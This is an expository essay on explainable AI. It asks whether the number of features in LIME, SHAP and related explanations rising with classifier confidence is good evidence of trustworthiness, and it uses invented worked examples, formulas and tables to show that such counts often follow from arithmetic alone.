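# Prediction Confidence and the Number of Features in a Classifier's Explanation

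## The argument from feature counts to trust

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or scans into healthy and diseased. Most classifiers learn their rule from labelled examples, and the rule is often too complex for anyone to read. Researchers have therefore developed methods that produce a *local explanation*, which explains a single prediction in terms of the input's features. A feature may be a word in a text, a patch of an image or a column in a table. Some local explanations report two contributing features and others report ten. This number, the *feature count*, always depends on some rule for what counts as contributing.

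Suppose a classifier's more confident predictions tend to have explanations with more features. This pattern suggests that the classifier is more confident when it has more evidence, so a user might take it as a reason to trust both the predictions and the explanations.

In an invented example, a classifier sorts reviews of kitchen appliances into positive and negative. It has one weight for each word in its vocabulary, adds up the weights of the words that occur in a review, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. Any word in these two reviews that is not in the last row of the table has a weight of zero.

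| | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Excellent blender, sturdy and quiet, easy to clean. I recommend it." | "Quiet. It works." |
| Prediction | Positive | Positive |
| Total of the weights | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Confidence | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Contributing words | excellent (+1.1), sturdy (+0.8), recommend (+0.7), quiet (+0.5), easy (+0.4) | quiet (+0.5), works (+0.3) |

The classifier is more confident about Review A, and the list of features for Review A is longer. Most readers would probably find this reasonable.

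### Confidence, logit and calibration

*Confidence* here means the probability that the classifier assigns to the class it predicts. In the example it comes from the total of the weights, which is the classifier's *logit*: its raw score before it turns that score into a probability. With two classes, a logit $z$ gives the positive class the probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A logit of zero gives a probability of 0.5 and marks the decision boundary, where the prediction switches from one class to the other. The further the logit is from zero in either direction, the higher the confidence. The classifier would label a review with a logit of −3.5 "negative" with a confidence of 0.97, the same as for Review A.

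The logit is also the logarithm of the odds. A logit of 3.5 corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, and a logit of 0.8 to odds of a little over 2 to 1. How much a given increase in the logit changes the probability depends on the starting logit. Raising the logit from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the probability, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03.

The formula does not guarantee *calibration*, which is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that prove correct. When a well-calibrated classifier makes predictions with a confidence of about 0.97, roughly 97 in 100 are right. If only 80 in 100 are right, the classifier is overconfident, even though it may well be right about Review A. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions and cannot be judged from a single one. Good calibration also does not make a classifier useful. If half of all reviews are positive,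 a program that outputs 0.5 for every review is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

### How LIME and SHAP build an explanation

The invented classifier's weights are visible, so a reader can list the contributing words directly from them. A large neural network has no such list, so a separate method has to construct one. Two especially common methods give each feature an *attribution*, a signed number for how much that feature moved the output.

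The first is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME runs the classifier many times on altered versions of the input and fits a simple model to the changes in output. It needs no access to the classifier's internals. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes what the standard software does with a text.

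Take Review A, which has eleven distinct words. LIME draws a random number between one and eleven and deletes that many words, again at random; a word that occurs more than once disappears everywhere. It repeats this 5,000 times by default. The classifier then assigns each damaged copy a probability for the class under study. Copies that stay close to the original count for more in what follows. If a copy has lost $s$ of its $d$ distinct words, its weight is

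$$\pi=\exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is a bandwidth setting with a default of 0.25. A copy of Review A that keeps ten of the eleven words gets a weight of 0.98, and a copy that keeps a single word gets 0.02. LIME finally fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's probability from the presence or absence of each word. The coefficients of this model are the explanation. A coefficient of 0.1 for "excellent" would mean that, among texts close to Review A, the presence of the word raises the probability of "positive" by about 0.1.

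In the general notation of Ribeiro and colleagues, the explanation of an input $x$ is

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is a candidate simple model, $z$ is an altered copy of the input, and $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros recording which words $z$ still contains. The sum measures how badly $g$ approximates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity. For text, the penalty limits $g$ to $K$ words by being zero up to that number and infinite beyond it. An exact search under this limit is intractable, so the method first selects $K$ words with the lasso, a standard technique for sparse regression, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. The user chooses $K$, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 10 in their simulated experiments.

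SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from a different question. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed it from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. The features are the players and the output of the classifier is what they win together. Let $F$ be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the subset $S$ are known. The attribution of feature $i$ is then

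$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of feature $i$, the change in output when $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The attribution is thus the average of $i$'s marginal contributions over all orderings.

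Review B is short enough to do by hand. Suppose that an unknown word is simply a deleted word. With no words at all the probability of "positive" is 0.500. With "quiet" alone it is 0.622, with "works" alone 0.574, and with both 0.690. If "quiet" arrives first it adds 0.122, and if it arrives second it adds 0.116, so its attribution is 0.119. The same reckoning gives "works" 0.071. The two add up to 0.190, which is the final probability minus the starting point of 0.500. This holds in general:

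$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i$$

where $\phi_0$ is the *base value*, the output when no feature is known. Lundberg and Lee call the property local accuracy. On the logit scale the example is simpler still, because the order of arrival makes no difference: "quiet" gets 0.5 and "works" gets 0.3, exactly their weights.

SHAP values satisfy two conditions besides local accuracy. A feature missing from the input gets an attribution of zero, and under the consistency condition, a feature's attribution must not fall if the classifier changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that represent the output as a sum of feature effects, only the Shapley values meet all three conditions. The theorem takes the function $v$ as given, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of $v$ has its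 own consequences.

The reviews show why. Deleting a word is one way to treat it as unknown. Lundberg and Lee instead average the classifier's output over the values that the unknown features might take. For a linear model with independent features, that turns the attribution into the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average, $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$. If "quiet" occurs in one review out of five, its attribution in Review B drops from 0.5 to 0.4 on the logit scale. "Excellent", which does not occur in Review B at all, now gets one too: if one review in ten contains it, its absence contributes −0.11. (It does not count as "missing" in the sense of the theorem, since the classifier knows that the word is absent.)

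*To trust or not to trust an explanation* points out that LIME users fix the number of features in advance, while SHAP scores every feature and users then decide how many to keep.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

Ribeiro and colleagues separate two kinds of trust: trusting a prediction enough to act on it, and trusting a model to behave reasonably in use. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that whether the explanation is trustworthy is a separate question, and not an obvious one. People who call a classifier or its explanations "reliable" may therefore mean any of four things.

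They may mean that the prediction is *correct*: the review really is positive.

People who call an explanation trustworthy may mean that it is *faithful*, in that it matches what the classifier actually computes. Researchers test this in several ways, such as measuring how well LIME's simple model reproduces the classifier's output on altered copies of the input. If a classifier relies on bad reasons, a faithful explanation should show them.

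They may mean that the explanation is *stable*, so that a second run on the same input and classifier gives much the same result. Runs can differ because LIME deletes words at random and because SHAP software has to sample subsets of the features when there are many. Exact SHAP values require the classifier's output for every subset, and the eleven words of Review A already have 2,048. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* measures stability by the overlap between the sets of features that different runs select, which is the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. If two runs on Review A each list five words and agree on four, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that rankings of features can be unstable even when the prediction is confident.

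Finally, they may mean that the *reasons are sound*. The pattern the classifier uses would then justify the label beyond the data at hand, and a competent person would agree that it does. Judging this requires knowledge of the subject, which repetition and curve-fitting can't supply.

It is easy to have some of these four without the others. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. If the explanation is faithful, the classifier was reaching correct answers for reasons that have nothing to do with religion. A classifier trained on the same collection was 57.3%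 accurate on ordinary web pages about the two subjects.

The reverse also happens. In another example from Ribeiro and colleagues, an image network's top prediction for a picture of an acoustic guitar was "electric guitar". The explanation highlighted the fretboard, which both instruments have. They thought such an explanation should increase trust in the network even though the prediction was wrong, because the mistake was not unreasonable.

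A program that always returned the first five words of a text as its "explanation" would get a perfect stability score of 1 without using the classifier. Conversely, an unstable method can give answers that are each correct but incomplete. If the classifier relies equally on two words and the list has room for only one, separate runs may name different words.

### The argument in four steps

*Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints* (Ramon, Farrokhnia and colleagues, 2021) reports a version of the pattern in the two reviews. Ramon and colleagues trained classifiers to predict personality traits from the bank transactions of 6,408 people. For individual predictions, they counted how many features had to change before the predicted class changed. This number tended to be larger for more confident predictions, with a correlation of .68 for neuroticism. They present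 explanations as an aid to validating and questioning such models, and do not offer the correlation as proof that a model deserves trust. The argument below, which does, is a reconstruction.

1. Across inputs, a classifier's confidence rises with the feature count of the explanation.
2. The explanation reports features that the classifier used.
3. Each further feature is a further piece of evidence for the prediction.
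4. A classifier that is surer when it has more evidence reasons soundly, so its predictions and its explanations deserve trust.

Step 1 is a statistical claim about many inputs, and anyone with a classifier, an explanation method and a counting rule can check it. The two reviews illustrate such a relation but are far too few to establish one. Step 2 is the claim that the explanation is faithful to the classifier, which the argument needs because the count comes from the explanation but the conclusion is about the classifier. Step 3 is the claim that the features are reasons, so that "sturdy" and "easy" in Review A are separate grounds, in addition to "excellent", for thinking that the buyer was pleased. Step 4 is the inference from how confidence varies to the conclusion that the classifier reasons soundly, and then to trust in its predictions and explanations. "Reasons" is a figure of speech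 here, and "reasons soundly" has to mean that the classifier's predictions rest on good grounds, which is the fourth sense of reliability above.

A reasonable person could find this attractive, and the best ground for doing so lies in probability theory. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, build explanations from a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis $h$, a rival $h'$ and some evidence $e$, Bayes' rule gives

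$$\log\frac{P(h\mid e)}{P(h'\mid e)}=\log\frac{P(h)}{P(h')}+\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid h')}$$

The left side is the log odds after seeing the evidence, and the first term on the right is the log odds before. The last term is the weight of the evidence. When the evidence has several parts, its weight is a sum of one term for each part, and each term takes account of the parts before it.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows that a fever roughly doubles the odds of flu. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, and the patient has three more symptoms, each of which doubles the odds again given the symptoms already noted. The probability rises to 18%, then 31%, 47% and 64%. In this case, confidence should grow with the number of findings, and it does. The logit of a two-class classifier is also a log odds, and SHAP can present it as a base value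 plus a sum of contributions from features. Steps 3 and 4 are appealing mostly because this sum resembles the doctor's, in which each symptom adds to the log odds. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also cite old experimental findings that the confidence people express is proportional to log odds, so the scale may suit human judgement too.

In everyday life, too, a diagnosis that rests on five findings seems safer than one that rests on a single finding, if only because one of the five could be wrong without invalidating the others. Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024) found something similar in image recognition. In *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, they counted the separate regions of a picture that would each be enough, alone, for a network to keep its prediction. Predictions were correct more often for pictures with more of these regions.

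Feature counts are also attractive because they require only the input and the classifier. Measuring accuracy or calibration requires the right answers, which nobody has yet for new inputs. Accuracy on test data can also mislead, as the newsgroup classifier's 94% did, and someone misled by it has good reason to look for a second sign of quality, preferably one available for each prediction at the time of use.

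Longer explanations may also persuade people to trust wrong outputs. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) describes a user study in which participants rated their confidence in a model's output given different amounts of explanation. They were fairly confident in correct outputs however much explanation they saw, but their confidence in wrong outputs tended to rise with the amount of explanation.

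## What counts as a contributing feature

Researchers count the features in an explanation in several ways, and the count for a single prediction can vary widely depending on the rule. Five rules matter for the argument. Four of them count features of the input, and two invented documents show how much those four counts can differ.

The classifier works like the one for kitchen reviews, except that it adds a constant of −1.2, called the *bias*, to the sum of the weights. It therefore labels an empty document negative. Document A has three words, with weights of 3.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Document B has eight words, each with a weight of 0.5. The weights in each document add up to 4.0, so both have a logit of 2.8 and a confidence of 0.943. If the explanation starts from an empty document, each word's attribution on the logit scale equals its weight.

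| Counting rule | What it measures | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions above a cut-off of 0.3 | How many words moved the logit by more than 0.3 | 3 | 8 |
| Effective number of features | How many equally important words would be just as spread out | 1.9 | 8 |
| Sufficient set | The fewest words that keep the prediction positive when all others are absent | 1 | 3 |
| Removal set | The fewest words whose deletion makes the prediction negative | 1 | 6 |

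The classifier assigns the same confidence to its predictions for both documents, so the differences between the last two columns come entirely from how the evidence is spread across the words. The fifth rule counts active units inside a neural network, and this classifier has no such units.

### Attributions above a cut-off

The simplest rule counts the features whose attribution is larger than a cut-off $\tau$, whatever its sign:

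$$n_\tau(x)=\bigl|\{i:|\phi_i(x)|>\tau\}\bigr|$$

With a cut-off of zero, every feature with a non-zero attribution counts. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) uses the number of such features to measure an explanation's complexity. This cut-off works well when the attributions are exact, as they are here. Estimates based on random samples are rarely exactly zero, however, so a cut-off of zero would often count nearly every feature. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that process documents, measures the share of features with a "non-negligible" attribution, which requires a decision about what is negligible.

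The choice of cut-off can determine which document has more contributing words. At a cut-off of 0.3, Document A has 3 and Document B has 8. At 0.45 the counts are 1 and 8, and at 0.6 they are 1 and 0, so no word in Document B counts as contributing even though the classifier is 94% confident. A cut-off set as a share of the total attribution has the same problem. Each word in Document B has a share of 12.5%, so a cut-off of 15% also gives counts of 1 and 0.

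The rule also has to address features that are evidence against the prediction. The formula above includes them, but the image display in the LIME software leaves them out by default.

A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists alternatives to a single raw count. One divides the count by the number of features in the input. At a cut-off of 0.3, this gives 3/3 for Document A and 8/8 for Document B, so the difference disappears. Another counts features at many cut-offs and integrates over the resulting curve. A word with an attribution of 0.5 counts at every cut-off from 0 to 0.5, so it adds 0.5 to the area under the curve. The total area is therefore the sum of the absolute attributions, which is 4.0 for both documents although Document B has more words.

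### The effective number of features

The effective number needs no cut-off. It starts from each feature's share of the total attribution:

$$p_i=\frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j|\phi_j|},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=e^{H}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the shares, and *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines complexity as this entropy. $H$ is zero when one feature has all the attribution and highest when all features have equal shares. Taking the exponential converts $H$ to an effective number of features, because $n$ equal shares give $H = \ln n$ and so $e^H = n$.

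In Document A, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.639 and its exponential is 1.9. The two weak words together add about 0.9 to the count, whereas a cut-off would count each of them fully or not at all. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) similarly contrasts entropy with measures that treat every feature as either included or excluded.

The effective number's main weakness is that it is sensitive to many tiny attributions. Suppose Document A had another hundred words, fifty with an attribution of +0.01 and fifty with −0.01. These attributions cancel out, so the logit and the confidence stay the same, and the count at a cut-off of 0.3 is still 3, but the effective number rises from 1.9 to 6.9. Random errors in estimated attributions can have the same effect.

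*DocXEval* normalizes the entropy so that inputs with different numbers of features can be compared. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of words, gives 0.58 for Document A and 1 for Document B. A document with two equally weighted words would also get 1, because the normalized figure measures how even the shares are and is no longer a count.

### Sufficient sets

A sufficient set is a smallest group of features that is enough to keep the prediction. With all other words absent, the strong word in Document A gives a logit of 2.0 and is enough by itself. In Document B, two words give −0.2 and three give 0.3, so the smallest sufficient set has three words. (The number of separately sufficient regions, which Kawano and colleagues counted in images, is a different quantity. Its equivalent is 1 for Document A and 2 for Document B, which has enough words for two groups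 of three.)

Making the other words absent is only one option. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) distinguishes three ways to set the other features: to fixed baseline values, to random values from some distribution, or to the most damaging values that an adversarial search can find within a certain distance of the input.

The strictest definition requires the prediction to hold for every possible combination of values of the other features. Under this definition, the absence of a word can count as a contributing feature. Suppose the classifier's vocabulary includes "refund", with a weight of −2.5, and neither document contains it. If "refund" can appear, the strong word in Document A is no longer enough, because the logit could fall to −0.5. The smallest sufficient set then has two features, the presence of the strong word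 and the absence of "refund". For Document B, the smallest set grows from three features to four.

Testing the strict condition can also be impossible. *MiSS* (2026), a method for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, works by running the classifier on altered inputs. With continuous features there are infinitely many alterations, so no number of runs can establish that the prediction always holds. *MiSS* therefore requires it to hold only with a probability that the user chooses. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines this kind of set in general terms. Let $f(x_S;z_{\bar S})$ be the predicted class when the features in $S$ keep their values from the input $x$ and the rest take values $z$ from a distribution $\mathcal D$. The set $S$ is then sufficient at level $\delta$ if

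$$\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[f(x_S;z_{\bar S})=f(x)\bigr]\ge\delta$$

The level matters a great deal. Suppose that each word outside the set stays in the document with a probability of one half, and that no new words can appear. The smallest sufficient sets then have the following sizes:

| Required probability $\delta$ | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 2 |
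| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The count of zero is correct for Document B. Any three of its eight words are enough for the prediction, and if each word is randomly kept or removed, at least three remain in 219 of the 256 possible cases, or 86%. Document A always needs its strong word because the prediction fails without it.

The effect can be far larger in models with more features. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) describes a linear model and an input for which every strict sufficient set has 251 features. It also notes that, even in a linear model, lowering the required probability from 1 to 0.999999 can make the smallest sufficient set arbitrarily smaller.

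Searching for the smallest set takes a lot of computation, so methods use shortcuts. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* ranks the features by attribution and defines *effective complexity* as the smallest number of top-ranked features that keeps the expected loss within a tolerance. The result therefore depends on the ranking as well as the classifier. *MiSS* assumes that adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Under this assumption, testing the removal of one feature at a time is enough to show that a set contains no smaller sufficient set. The assumption can fail when some features support the prediction and others count against it. If Document A contained "refund", its strong word would still be sufficient with all other words absent, but adding "refund" would make the set insufficient.

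### Removal sets

The opposite approach is to look for the features that the prediction cannot do without. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, developed it for text classifiers, including one that helps advertisers avoid web pages with adult content. Let $W_D$ be the set of words in a document $D$, and let $C$ be the classifier. A set of words $E$ explains the classification of $D$ if

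$$E\subseteq W_D,\qquad C(D\setminus E)\neq C(D),\qquad C(D\setminus E')=C(D)\;\text{ for every } E'\subsetneq E$$

The explanation $E$ is a set of words from the document such that deleting all of them changes the predicted class, but deleting only some of them does not. The size of the explanation is the number of words in $E$. In one example from Martens and Provost, deleting six words, including "welcome" and "enter", removes a web page's "adult" label. Martens and Provost found "welcome" strange until they noticed that adult sites often open with a greeting page that asks visitors to confirm their age.

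Deleting the strong word from Document A lowers the logit to −0.4 and changes the prediction. Document B's logit is still 0.3 after five deletions and becomes negative at the sixth. Any three of its words are enough for a positive prediction, so changing it means leaving no more than two. The removal count grows with the amount of spare evidence, while the sufficient count does not. If Document B had twenty words of 0.5, three would still be enough, but changing the prediction would require deleting eighteen.

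The definition does not guarantee that $E$ is as small as possible. Consider a third document with weights of 1.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 and a logit of 1.0. Deleting the first word makes the logit negative, and so does deleting the other three, but deleting only two of those three does not. Both sets therefore satisfy the definition, with sizes of 1 and 3. Martens and Provost distinguish such *minimal* sets from *minimum-sized* ones, and researchers who report a count have to state which kind they used.

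Finding the smallest set by trial and error is impractical for long documents, because 500 distinct words form about 255 billion groups of five. Martens and Provost's algorithm first deletes each word separately, then repeatedly extends the combination that has moved the score furthest towards another class. They proved that for linear two-class models, the first set it finds is as small as possible. This isn't guaranteed for non-linear models, so the count may be too high.

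Some predictions have no removal set. If a document contains no words with negative weights and the classifier still calls it negative, deleting words cannot make it positive. Martens and Provost therefore explain only predictions of the class of interest, such as "adult", and treat the other class as the default. Anyone comparing removal counts with confidence will have to leave out predictions without a removal set, which may well differ from the rest.

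*Unifying Formal Explanations* includes a version in which a set of features qualifies if varying them at random changes the prediction with more than a given probability. Suppose again that each varied word has a one-half probability of staying in the document. Varying the strong word in Document A then changes the prediction half the time, while varying all eight words in Document B changes its prediction only 14% of the time. At a threshold of 20%, Document A has a qualifying set of one word and Document B has none.

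The counts that Ramon and colleagues compared with confidence in their study of bank transactions belong to this family.

### Active units inside the network

Researchers can also count features inside the classifier. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, which are hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild these activations using only a few of its many units at a time. Ideally, each unit stands for one recognizable concept.

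*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applies this technique to a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. The classifier splits an article into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by 768 numbers at the layer the paper examines. The autoencoder has 6,144 units, one of which responds to sports statistics.

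Kerrigan and colleagues consider a unit active for an article if it is active for at least one token. If $a_j(x_t)$ is the activation of unit $j$ for token $t$, the corresponding count for an article is

$$n_{\text{units}}(x)=\Bigl|\bigcup_t\{j:a_j(x_t)>0\}\Bigr|$$

Kerrigan and colleagues set the autoencoder to have exactly 8 active units per token. An article of 50 tokens can therefore have anywhere from 8 to 400 different active units, depending on how many its tokens share. Longer articles have more chances to activate new units, so this count partly measures length. Padding tokens, which make texts equally long for processing, can also affect the count. Kerrigan and colleagues mention ignoring them as a possible improvement to their analysis.

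A unit can also be active without contributing to the prediction. It may respond to something in the article that doesn't affect which topic the classifier chooses. Kerrigan and colleagues rank units by figures such as how often the classifier labels an article "sports" when the unit is active. Such a figure shows an association across many articles, whereas an attribution concerns the unit's effect on the prediction for a single article.

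### Settings that fix the count in advance

Some counts depend on a setting that the user chose before seeing any data. The clearest case is LIME's limit $K$ on the number of listed features, which reflects how many features people are willing to read rather than the evidence behind a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that $K$ could differ between inputs but kept it constant within each experiment, using 6 instead of 10 when they asked people to choose between two classifiers. The LIME software defaults to 10 for tabular data. *LEMON* (2021), a related method for classifiers that decide whether two records describe the same thing, uses 5 because that seemed a reasonable number for users to take in. In its tests, the quality of the explanations changed little once $K$ was 3 or more.

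$K$ is a maximum, so a short text can have fewer listed words. With a limit of 10, LIME can list at most three words for Document A and eight for Document B, and with a limit of 2 it lists two for each. Most real texts have more than ten distinct words, and their explanations would all list ten. The correlation between confidence $c$ and feature count $n$ is

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(c,n)}{s_c\,s_n}$$

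where $s_c$ and $s_n$ are the standard deviations. If every explanation lists ten features, both $s_n$ and the covariance are zero, and the correlation is undefined. No relation between confidence and the number of listed features can appear, however the classifier works. The same is true of the active units per token in the autoencoder of Kerrigan and colleagues, which always number 8.

Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, criticize an earlier evaluation framework on similar grounds. The earlier framework restricted LIME and SHAP to the same number of top features, which made it impossible to see whether one decision depended on more features than another. Without such a restriction, SHAP's list is as long as the input. An effective number can still vary under a fixed $K$, but it cannot exceed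 $K$, so if LIME lists only five words of Document B, the effective number is at most 5.

For images, the number of contributing features depends on how the user divides the picture. Single pixels mean little to people, so LIME usually works with segments of similar neighbouring pixels. The software's default limit of 100,000 features has no effect on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has only 50,176 pixels in total, so the segmentation alone determines how many features receive a coefficient. The display function shows five segments by default.

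Sevillano-García and colleagues divided pictures into square grids. Suppose a dog fills a quarter of a picture, and a total attribution of 4.0 is spread evenly over the dog. An 8 by 8 grid covers the dog with 16 patches, each with an attribution of 0.25, and a 16 by 16 grid covers it with 64 patches of about 0.06 each. If patches above a cut-off of 0.05 count as contributing features, the finer grid raises the count from 16 to 64. With a cut-off of 0.1, it lowers the count from 16 to 0, even though the picture, the classifier and the confidence are the same throughout. In their experiments with LIME, the grid also affected their score for how concise an explanation is, which dropped with a grid of 64 patches and rose again with finer grids.

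In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) compared explanations of predictions about which students would pass an online course. For the same network and the same 100 students, LIME gave high scores to a small group of features, while two versions of SHAP and two other methods spread lower scores over many more. The number of features scoring above a cut-off would therefore also depend on the explanation method, even for the same prediction.

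## When arithmetic alone produces the relation, removes it or reverses it

Documents A and B have the same confidence but very different feature counts. When confidence varies, the feature count can rise with it because of arithmetic alone. Many explanation methods produce attributions that add up to the classifier's output, and a sum of similar positive terms grows as terms are added. Other ways of counting features follow different arithmetic, and with them the same classifier can show no relation, or a count that falls as confidence rises.

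### How the count follows from the sum

SHAP's local accuracy condition, applied to the logit, requires the attributions to add up to the logit minus the base value. Some classifiers have such a sum built in. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) write it out for logistic regression and naive Bayes in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* In logistic regression, each feature adds its weight times its value to the logit. In naive Bayes, each feature adds the logarithm of the ratio of its value's probability in one class to that in the other.

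Suppose an explanation has $n$ non-zero attributions with an average of $\bar\phi$. Then

$$z-\phi_0=\sum_i\phi_i=n\bar\phi,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{z-\phi_0}{\bar\phi}$$

If $\bar\phi$ is about the same for every input, the count is just the logit shifted and rescaled. For the classifier with a bias of −1.2, if every word in the documents has a weight of 0.5, the count is $2(z+1.2)$, which anyone can calculate from the logit without seeing the document. Confidence is also a function of the logit, so a correlation between confidence and the count follows from the arithmetic and is not an independent check on anything.

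The relation can appear even when the attributions are wrong. Suppose a program reads only the logit and lists one randomly chosen word for every 0.5 by which the logit exceeds −1.2. In documents that also contain many zero-weight words, it would often list the wrong words, but always the right number of them. Step 1 of the argument would hold as well as it does for exact attributions, but step 2, which says that the explanation reports features the classifier used, would be false.

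Real attributions vary in size, which weakens the relation but does not easily destroy it. Suppose the attributions are independent draws with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the number of features. The covariance between the count and the logit is then $\mu\operatorname{Var}(n)$, the variance of the logit is $\mu^2\operatorname{Var}(n)+\sigma^2E[n]$, and the correlation is

$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\cdot\dfrac{E[n]}{\operatorname{Var}(n)}}}$$

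For equal numbers of documents with 3, 5, 8 and 12 words, the average length is 7 and the variance is 11.5. If all attributions are equal, the correlation is 1. It is still 0.79 when the standard deviation of the attributions equals their mean, and 0.54 when the standard deviation is twice the mean.

The relation depends on the signs of the weights. A document with twelve words of +0.5 and four of −0.5 has the same total as Document B, 4.0, but twice as many contributing words. The relation also depends on strong features being no more common among confident predictions than among doubtful ones. A document whose only word has a weight of 6.0 gets a logit of 4.8 and a confidence of 0.992 with a count of 1. If most of a classifier's high-confidence predictions came from single strong words, the additive count would fall as confidence rose. A positive correlation therefore partly reflects how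 the classifier's weights are spread over its vocabulary.

### Four counts for one classifier

The next table uses the same classifier and varies only the document's length. Every word has a weight of 0.5, and the bias is −1.2. The third row is Document B.

| Words | Logit | Confidence | Attributions above 0.3 | Removal set | Sufficient set | Words whose deletion lowers the probability by at least 0.05 |
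|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.574 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.786 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 0.943 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 | 4.8 | 0.992 | 12 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Correlation with confidence | | | 0.92 | 0.92 | undefined | −0.68 |

The attributions are on the logit scale, so the number above 0.3 rises with their sum. That number has a correlation of exactly 1 with the logit, and its correlation with confidence is lower, at 0.92, only because probability is a nonlinear function of the logit.

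The removal count rises for a closely related reason. To change the prediction, the deleted words must take away the whole logit, so the count is the logit divided by 0.5 and rounded up: 0.6 becomes 1, 2.6 becomes 3, 5.6 becomes 6 and 9.6 becomes 10. It therefore measures the distance to the decision boundary in words. Neural networks behave similarly. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) remark in *A Sea of Words* that changing the prediction for a confidently classified document requires removing many of its words. Ramon and colleagues also compared counts of this kind with confidence and found a positive correlation, which the definition would lead us to expect whether or not the classifier's reasons are sound.

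The sufficient set stays at three words because extra evidence does not enlarge it. Someone who counted the words in sufficient sets would find no relation with confidence, while someone who used the last column would conclude that more confident predictions rest on fewer words.

### Saturation and redundancy

The last column falls because the probability curve flattens. Deleting one word always lowers the logit by 0.5, but it lowers the probability by 0.124 in the three-word document, 0.096 with five words, 0.034 with eight and 0.005 with twelve. For a word with a small weight $w$, the change is roughly

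$$\Delta p\approx w\,p(1-p)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at the decision boundary, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.008 at a confidence of 0.992. This flattening is called *saturation*. Each word still contributes the same amount to the sum, but the number of words that count changes abruptly. In a seven-word document where each deletion lowers the confidence by 0.051, all seven words count, but adding an eighth word of the same weight reduces the effect of each deletion enough that none of them do.

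The direction of the relation depends on the cut-off, and neither 0.1 nor 0.005 is obviously unreasonable. At 0.1, the four documents have feature counts of 3, 0, 0 and 0, and the correlation with confidence is −0.88. At 0.005, the counts are 3, 5, 8 and 12, and the correlation is 0.92.

The scale matters for the standard methods too. LIME normally works with probabilities, while SHAP can explain either the probability or the logit. On the probability scale, the base value for the four documents is 0.231, the output for an empty document, so all the attributions together can never exceed 0.769, however many words there are. The words in each document are interchangeable and receive equal shares:

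| Words | SHAP attribution per word, logit scale | SHAP attribution per word, probability scale |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.114 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.111 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.089 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.063 |

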